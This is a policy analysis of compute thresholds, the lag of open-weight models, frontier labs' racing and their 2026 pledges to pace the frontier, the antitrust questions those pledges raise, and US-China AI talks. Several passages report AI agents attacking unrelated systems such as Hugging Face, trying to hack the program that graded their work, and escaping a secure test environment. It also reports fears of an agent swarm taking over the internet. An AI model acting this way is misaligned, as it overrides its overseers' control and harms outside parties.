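The cost of training a model of a given quality falls as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. For example, training a program to identify objects in photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2025).

Making AI training more efficient has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance than before. Suppose that a large developer, a medium-sized company and a university group each spend a fixed amount every year. The large developer reaches a new capability first, the company reaches it later and the university later still. By then, the large developer has usually moved on to something better, so it can keep its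 lead even as its old capabilities spread.

The largest developers' lead can shrink if extra performance stops being useful, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits. It can also grow, because these developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep some discoveries secret. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone gets its capabilities at once, without training anything.

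The two effects have opposite implications for the number of parties. If the danger always comes from the most advanced model, the limit can rise with the frontier and the number of parties can stay small. If the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the limit has to fall each year and more parties have to join. An agreement meant to prevent both dangers would need a high limit for the leaders' new models and a falling limit for everyone else.

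#### How fast the gains are

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of two to six times a year, so the same performance took between a half and a sixth as much compute as the year before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates roughly four to eight times, with wide margins of error. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is ten times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

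The highest figures are for catching up to performance that some model has already reached, which is what matters most for the number of parties. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the compute needed to match such performance fell between 2023 and 2025. It found that this compute fell 16-fold or 60-fold per year, depending on how the results are averaged. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

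The table applies four of these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Time until it takes 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until it takes 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Historical average that Scher and colleagues use | 23 months | 6.3 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 11 months | 3 years |
| 20× | MIRI's forecast | 8 months | 2.3 years |
| 60× | MIRI's higher estimate | 6 months | 1.7 years |

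The third column shows when a site too small for satellites to find could reproduce the capability within a year. Even at the slowest rate, that is less than two years away. By the time shown in the last column, 79 chips would be enough, and the number of organizations that could do it would have grown from a few dozen to thousands.

Small developers probably gain less than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most gains came from a few changes that help large runs far more than small ones. It estimates a total gain over about a decade of roughly 3,360 times at the frontier, but perhaps only 20 times for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI points out that the experiments behind these estimates used far less compute than real models do, so the frontier figure involves a long extrapolation.

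Better data may also explain much of the measured gain, and some of that data comes from stronger models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a large one. In one early case, this preserved 97% of the large model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Such gains reach small developers only while someone else is building stronger models.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that is still true, an agreement that limits the leaders' compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that brings smaller developers into range.

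### Training spread over many sites

Koopmanschap and Barten name training over slower connections between chips as one of the trends that make a limit harder to maintain.

If such training becomes practical, one party could spread a run over several sites, each too small to attract attention. The number of parties would stay the same, but inspectors would have many more places to search. Several small owners could also combine their chips, so a count of the organizations with enough chips of their own would understate how many could take part in a violation. Pooling is unlikely to matter much at 10²⁷ FLOP, because an owner of 1,000 chips would need about 80 partners of the same size for a year-long run, and a group that large would be hard to keep secret. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a few small owners might be enough.

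Scher and colleagues anticipate this in their draft, which treats chips as a single set if they work together over a network, wherever they are. The draft also bans research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. This definition of a set closes the legal gap, but someone still has to discover that the chips are connected. Banning the research might do more, though much of it is already public.

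### Limiting only the leaders

One reply is that an agreement doesn't need to cover everyone at first, because the leaders reach dangerous capabilities before anyone else. Limiting them would therefore delay those capabilities worldwide. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue for watching the largest clusters, where the most capable models are likely to appear.

How long this would work depends on how far behind the followers are. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. The estimates from 2026 differ by type of test:

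- **General ability.** Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.
- **Hacking.** The British government's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.
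- **Private tests.** *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, compared with four to six on public ones.

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen. Even so, the gap is less than a year. It has been short for some time. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*.

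The followers manage this with much less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With a tenth of the leader's compute and no other help, a follower would take about a year to catch up if efficiency improved tenfold each year, or two years if it improved threefold. Most measured gaps are shorter than that, which suggests followers save time by copying the leaders, including through distillation.

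If the leaders stopped, the followers would probably catch up within several months. Their progress would then slow, because they would have nobody ahead to copy and would have to find new advances with less compute. Limiting only the leaders is therefore more useful than the short gap suggests, as long as the followers don't quickly get more chips.

The main weakness is that the leaders would lose their advantage. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The two comparisons measure different things, but such news would put any leader under pressure to resume. A limit that also covered the leading Chinese developers would relieve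 some of that pressure and could last longer, perhaps the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect from a pause by both countries.

Limits on training also don't stop people from using models that are already public, even if one turns out to be dangerous. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. Anyone with such a card can run one of these models without training anything.

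A limit on the leaders could therefore give the parties between several months and a couple of years to start tracking new chips, the measure that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to keep working however far the limit falls. Inspectors may later have to find any untracked chips that suppliers sell in the meantime.

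## What the leading AI firms did: competition, and the attempt of 2026 to slow down together

In 2025 and early 2026 the leading AI developers rushed out new models and loosened some of their safety promises. Then, on a single Saturday in September 2026, the heads of four of them endorsed a slower pace. The rush looks like the race that critics of the small-numbers argument expect, while the endorsements look like the quick bargain that its advocates expect. How strongly these events support either side depends on what the firms would have done without rivals and what they actually agreed to.

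### Racing or growing demand

A firm that buys more chips every year may be racing its rivals, or it may have more customers. If a rival disappeared, a firm that was only meeting demand would grow faster because it would take on the rival's customers, whereas a firm that was racing could test its models for longer and spend less on research. Nobody can test this directly, but some of what firms do fits one explanation better than the other.

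| Conduct | Fits growing demand | Fits racing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI expected to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training | Partly, as better models attract customers | Yes |
| SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a rival | Yes | No |
| OpenAI put other projects aside after Google released Gemini 3 | Partly | Yes |
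| OpenAI gave safety testers days instead of months | Hardly | Yes |

Spending is the most cited evidence but also the weakest. Release dates are somewhat better. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and postponed work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, February 5, 2026. But phone makers and film studios also time their launches around each other, so release dates alone don't show that the competition is dangerous.

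The more worrying sign is a developer cutting safety work. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. In September 2026 the New York Times described emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into outside systems. Such haste is consistent with a race, but executives can also hurry to please customers or investors.

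### Safety policies that mention competitors

Three developers have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

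Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train a more capable model unless adequate safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training. Time reported that the company would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

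These revisions are better evidence of racing than any spending figure, because the firms give competition as a reason for them. They are less useful for judging how often a firm has actually relaxed a safeguard.

The effect of a clause that lets a firm match the least careful developer depends on the number of firms. With fifty developers, at least one would nearly always be careless, so the clause would amount to permanent permission to relax safeguards. With three, each firm knows that its lapse could release the other two, which gives it a reason to keep its safeguards in place. That deterrent works only if the firms can see one another's safeguards, and a single lapse could still lead all three to relax them.

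Competition can also raise standards, and Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how Anthropic tries to make this happen. When someone joins the company because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the firms they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible in a field where a handful of employers compete for the same researchers, and it should work best for practices that barely slow a company down. Amodei also admits a tension in the strategy, which works better for the company in the lead even though staying in the lead accelerates everyone.

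### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

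The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

The signatories' testimony is evidence of racing because they watch the decisions being made. But they are a self-selected group, since employees who saw no dangerous race had no reason to sign.

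John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because he thought the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, meaning that everyone would know it, know that the others knew it, and so on. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In the laboratory game that Martínez-Martínez and Normann studied, large groups failed to cooperate because each player doubted that all the rest would. A public list of names reduces that kind of doubt, but only a little, because signing requires almost no sacrifice and a chief scientist cannot bind an employer.

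Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, had meanwhile proposed a standards body for the industry. It could require every developer to run the same tests, so that none gained an advantage by skipping them. Common tests would slow development only if developers had to hold back models that failed.

### Four endorsements in nine hours

Two events made the matter urgent. During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the danger to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

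*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

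Amodei saw little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models do show such behavior, so researchers could now use extra time. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits a team of outside evaluators with the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the firm keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
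2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. This is the part of the plan most useful to a compute agreement, because evaluators inside the company could see how it was using its chips, which satellites and sales records cannot show.

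The second step is the agreement to restrain competition, and the essay contained no figure for it. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that firms would take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. It does not mean halting training or technical progress.

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. In Berkowitz's timeline of the replies, Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that the firms needed to pace the frontier. In an interview published the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

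That last reservation covered nearly everything an agreement would have to settle. None of the replies specified a date, a limit on compute or a model that the firm would hold back. Altman's decision on the public offering was the most concrete of them, but postponing a share sale does not in itself slow research. By the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

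The endorsements also came under unusual political pressure. Voters disliked data centers, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and some legislators wanted to stay in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the shared political threat may have done as much to bring the four together as their small number did.

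Amodei also warned in the essay that American firms could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead after that. In May, he had put that lead at 6 to 12 months in the most dangerous hacking abilities. A slowdown among American firms could therefore gain at most about a year, and quite possibly only half of one, while Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that held China back.

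### The government's reply

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Trump blamed a "conspiracy" for efforts to limit AI and asked why industry leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. A week after the essay, Trump announced an AI task force and an "AI czar" but gave few details.

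Late on September 12, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, it would show that they had wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules written for their own benefit, or had staged the whole thing for the election.

The dare was fair on matters where a firm could act alone, such as admitting evaluators. Anthropic could do that without anyone's permission, and Altman promised within days that OpenAI would do the same. The dare was less fair about speed, because a firm that slows down alone carries the whole burden and gets little of the benefit. In Gan's three-lab example, having one lab slow down alone removed much less of the danger than applying a single rule to all three.

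### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

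#### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

An antitrust case against the four firms would first have to show an agreement. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, a firm may slow down on its own, but rivals may not agree to restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct by rivals is not enough if each might have chosen it independently. The four firms can point out that their leaders only praised an essay.

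An older case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), supports the plaintiffs. A cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors complied. The Court found that this could amount to a conspiracy even without direct proof that the distributors had talked to one another, because each knew that the plan needed all of them. Amodei's essay was a similar invitation, made in public, and three rivals answered it the same day. Unlike the distributors, who carried out the plan, the four AI firms had not yet set a limit that they could carry out. The plaintiffs try to strengthen their case by dating the start of the coordination to the July statement.

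A court would next ask what kind of restraint this was. If competitors simply agree to cut output, judges condemn the agreement without examining its effects. For common safety standards, they weigh the benefits to buyers against the harm to competition. A limit on the rate of progress could fall into either category, because progress is part of what AI firms sell.

Safety is a weaker defense than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was unsafe, and left such judgments to Congress. The four firms would therefore do better to argue that common standards give customers a more reliable product, rather than that a race could end in catastrophe.

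One precedent also involves slowing down a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers' agreement delayed a safety improvement, whereas pacing is supposed to give safety work time to catch up. But the two agreements are similar in form, and a court could not rely on the firms' word to distinguish them.

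Finally, the subscribers must show a loss, or at least the threat of one if they want only a court order. They have lost nothing if the firms never slow down, so their case gets stronger the more faithfully the firms keep their agreement.

Federal class actions often take many months to reach a first ruling on whether they can proceed, so the question was probably still open in early December.

#### The case for an exemption and the case against

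Amodei had anticipated the problem. He suggested in the essay that the government might mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Without a waiver, company lawyers will probably keep the talks vague, and a vague agreement is hard to check.

A waiver from the Justice Department would bind only the department. Subscribers could still sue, so full protection would need an act of Congress. Congress has passed narrow protections before. Under the Defense Production Act, firms that cooperate in an emergency under official supervision can gain a defense against antitrust claims, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 for medical supplies. A similar arrangement for AI could cover discussions of specified topics, with officials present.

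Altman's view was that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. The plaintiffs agree with part of this. They don't object to a firm slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the firms asking Congress or the White House for regulation either. (American courts have protected joint requests to the government since the 1960s, even when the aim is to reduce competition.)

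Altman and Amodei seem to disagree less than it first appears, because they were mostly talking about different measures. The judgments of legal risk below are rough and based on the cases above.

| Measure | Needs rivals to agree | Antitrust risk | Slows the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm admits outside evaluators | No | Very low | Slightly |
| Firms tell each other about dangerous behavior in their models | Yes | Low, if they leave out commercial plans | No |
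| Firms adopt common safety tests | Yes | Moderate | Only if failing a test delays a model |
| Firms agree on a maximum rate of progress or amount of compute | Yes | High | Yes |
| Firms ask Congress together for a binding limit | Yes | Very low | Only if Congress acts |

The measures that barely affect speed don't need an antitrust exemption. An exemption matters for the one measure that would directly slow frontier AI development, where the objections are also strongest. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which the most powerful companies in history should get an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

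Laboratory evidence gives this worry some support. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, groups of four that had talked kept their prices high after the talking stopped. Conversations that help rivals agree on safety could also help them agree on prices, and even if a waiver covered only safety, executives would still know what they had learned about each other. That is a good reason to have officials present at the talks, or to have the government set the limit itself.

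The small number of firms makes the legal problem worse. If four of fifty developers agreed to slow down, their customers could switch to the other forty-six, and a court would have little reason to object. Concentration makes a pact among four firms useful for safety, but it also gives them the market power that antitrust law exists to restrain.

### The charge that pacing helps the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit two quarters in a row and spoke of a potential market of $30 trillion. The objection does not depend on Amodei being insincere, since someone who believes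 in the danger can still design a slowdown that preserves their own company's lead.

If pacing only froze Anthropic's lead, however, its three rivals should have refused. Musk had the most to lose from a freeze because SpaceXAI had the least compute of the four, yet he was the first to agree. One possible explanation is that a slowdown would save all four firms money. In Tullock's contest, equal rivals spend much of the prize's value trying to win it, and a truce would spare them that expense. Customers might then lose, because they would get better models later, as might smaller developers, who might have to meet rules written with the largest firms in mind.

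Trump's objection that regulation would bankrupt the firms conflicts with the charge that they are asking for it to enrich themselves. Both objections could be partly right about different rules. An annual audit is a minor expense for a giant company but a major one for a small company. A cap on compute would mainly hurt the giants, which have promised their suppliers enormous payments. Testing the charge therefore requires a specific rule to examine, and in September there was none.

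In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. On that view, firms cannot wait for legislators to finish. Critics of self-regulation can accept the comparison and still prefer public rules, even if private ones would be quicker.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed what the White House called both the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". (That day, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the official term for AI.) The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

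The terms fit on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
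- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The terms do not limit the pace of development or the amount of compute, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord morally binding. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

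*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, also describes the commitments as voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but said it left other questions unanswered. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which sums up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. Trump also promoted more data centers on the same occasion, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

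An outside auditor who visits to assess a company's controls is less demanding than Amodei's first step, and will see much less than a team with desks, badges and laptops. But an accord that covers every leading American developer, including Meta, has an advantage over the statements of September 12, because a firm that accepts an auditor need not worry that its closest domestic rivals have avoided one.

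| Company | July statement | September 12 | September 29 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei and Kaplan signed | Proposed the plan | Signed |
| OpenAI | Its chief scientist signed | Altman endorsed it | Signed |
| Google | DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed | Hassabis endorsed it | Signed |
| SpaceXAI | Musk did not join | Musk endorsed it | Signed |
| Meta | Meta AI's chief scientist signed | Not among the four | Signed |

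Within 17 days the group had grown from four companies to six, but the call for a slower pace was gone. In a similar case, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That promise was stricter on paper than the accord, and more than twice as many firms made it. But each firm set its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a firm that moved them.

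The government's part in the accord doesn't settle the antitrust question. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their plan to support gasoline prices, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Regular meetings about safety tests are probably lawful anyway. But if the firms used those meetings to agree to limit how fast they develop AI, Trump's signature would not protect them.

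### What changed by December

Anthropic carried out its clearest promise. Outside evaluators had begun work inside the company by November, according to Amodei's second essay. The closest commitment from any other firm was Altman's promise to follow.

OpenAI also stopped some of its own work. In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. This shows that a developer will sometimes stop alone, but it is limited evidence because OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. Its agents were out of control, and a class action over the Hugging Face attack had already shown that such incidents could be expensive. Pausing therefore protected the company whether or not its rivals paused too.

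Product development continued. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other tools designed to make AI more persistent and independent. The number of new models released in the autumn is a poor test of the September statements, since much of their training took place earlier and nobody had promised to release fewer. The amount of compute each firm gave to research after September 12 would be a better test, but the firms mostly keep those figures private.

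Compute orders give a partial answer, and they show no sign of a slowdown. By October, Anthropic expected its monthly payments to SpaceX to more than double from the original amount, and in November its prospectus listed its large minimum commitments to three cloud companies. A firm can honor such contracts and still slow down by using the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But a firm that expected a long, strict limit on compute would be reckless to commit to buying so much.

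In his second essay, in November, Amodei wrote that everything was now happening faster. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-directed improvement by AI, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic said it had taken its first voluntary steps toward these principles. The most prominent advocate of pacing among the firms had thus moved from asking rivals to coordinate, with some official help, to asking Congress to require it.

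The Chinese developers did not join the attempt to slow down. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. In early December the best open-weight model came from Moonshot, a Chinese firm, and trailed the leading closed models by about three months. American firms could cite this competition as a reason to hurry.

### How far the agreement of four firms supports the small-numbers argument

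Four rivals found common ground in a day, and it is hard to imagine forty doing so. Each chief executive could read the others' replies as they appeared, and knew that a missing name would stand out on such a short list. Hassabis, who answered last, could already read replies from three competitors. This is an advantage of a small group, and it may have mattered most for Musk, who had avoided earlier appeals.

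But it was an advantage in starting a negotiation. Bargaining is hard when a party has to give something up, and on September 12 nobody had to. The statements were closer to the chat between players in a laboratory market than to an agreement. After chatting, the players in those experiments chose actual prices, which everyone then saw. The AI firms never reached the stage where each had to set a number that the others could see.

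Later events fit this reading. Anthropic let evaluators in, which it could do alone. All five developers signed the accord, which asked for audits and board committees but did not limit how fast they developed AI. The proposal that needed several firms to hold back together produced only principles for a law. Adding or removing a firm would probably have changed little. The four firms lacked an agreed measure of pace, a lawful place to negotiate one, and some assurance about developers outside the group.

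The critics' claim is better supported but also incomplete. The firms, in their policies, and more than a thousand of their employees cite competition as a reason for not slowing down alone, and the leading developers are few and closely matched, as the critics say. But the evidence cannot show that a larger field would have raced less. In the same months, the four firms publicly endorsed a slower pace, against the president's wishes and at some legal risk, which is more than one would expect from relentless rivals.

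Less than three months passed between the essay and early December. The naval powers needed three years to get from failure in Geneva to success in London, so a slow start does not prove that the firms will fail. A better test will come when the evaluators at two or more rival developers can compare what they see, because a firm could then learn whether the others had slowed down before deciding whether to stay slow itself.

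## What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could bind firms in both countries, which the American firms that endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 had no way to do. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. They agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other of AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans in charge of military decisions. The published terms do not limit compute, require anyone to report it or allow anyone to inspect it.

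### From Bletchley to Beijing

In November 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration in England. The declaration says that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it commits the signatories to little beyond research and more meetings.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This restricted the use of AI, but neither country is known to have had plans that it ruled out. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the new Trump administration declined to.

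Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the visit with moving AI talks into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina project, was more guarded, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue.

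### The September summit

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Within about a week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel.

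Each government published a summary of Xi's state visit of September 23 to 25, and the passages on AI are nearly identical. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

| | White House | Chinese government |
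|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Limits, reports or inspections of compute | None | None |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is minor, but it is some reason for caution about relying on one side's account of what the other accepted.

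*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nothing published shows whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, or only about one that reached Chinese computers. A government that reports an incident also reveals something about what its developers have built, so if the duty to report is vague, each side has a reason to interpret it narrowly.

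A communication channel can still be a useful first step. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on all but underground nuclear tests that August, though they took nine more years to limit their missiles. But a channel works only if both sides use it, and China's defense minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

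Negotiating AI alongside trade gives the two sides more ways to reach a deal, since Bessent could in principle offer lower tariffs in return for restraint on AI. But a quarrel over something else could stop the AI talks. In July 2024, for example, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The American government also limited how far the talks could go. In a post that Stan quotes, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

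### The November round

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On November 10 Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

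Bessent had earlier suggested harder subjects for future rounds, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

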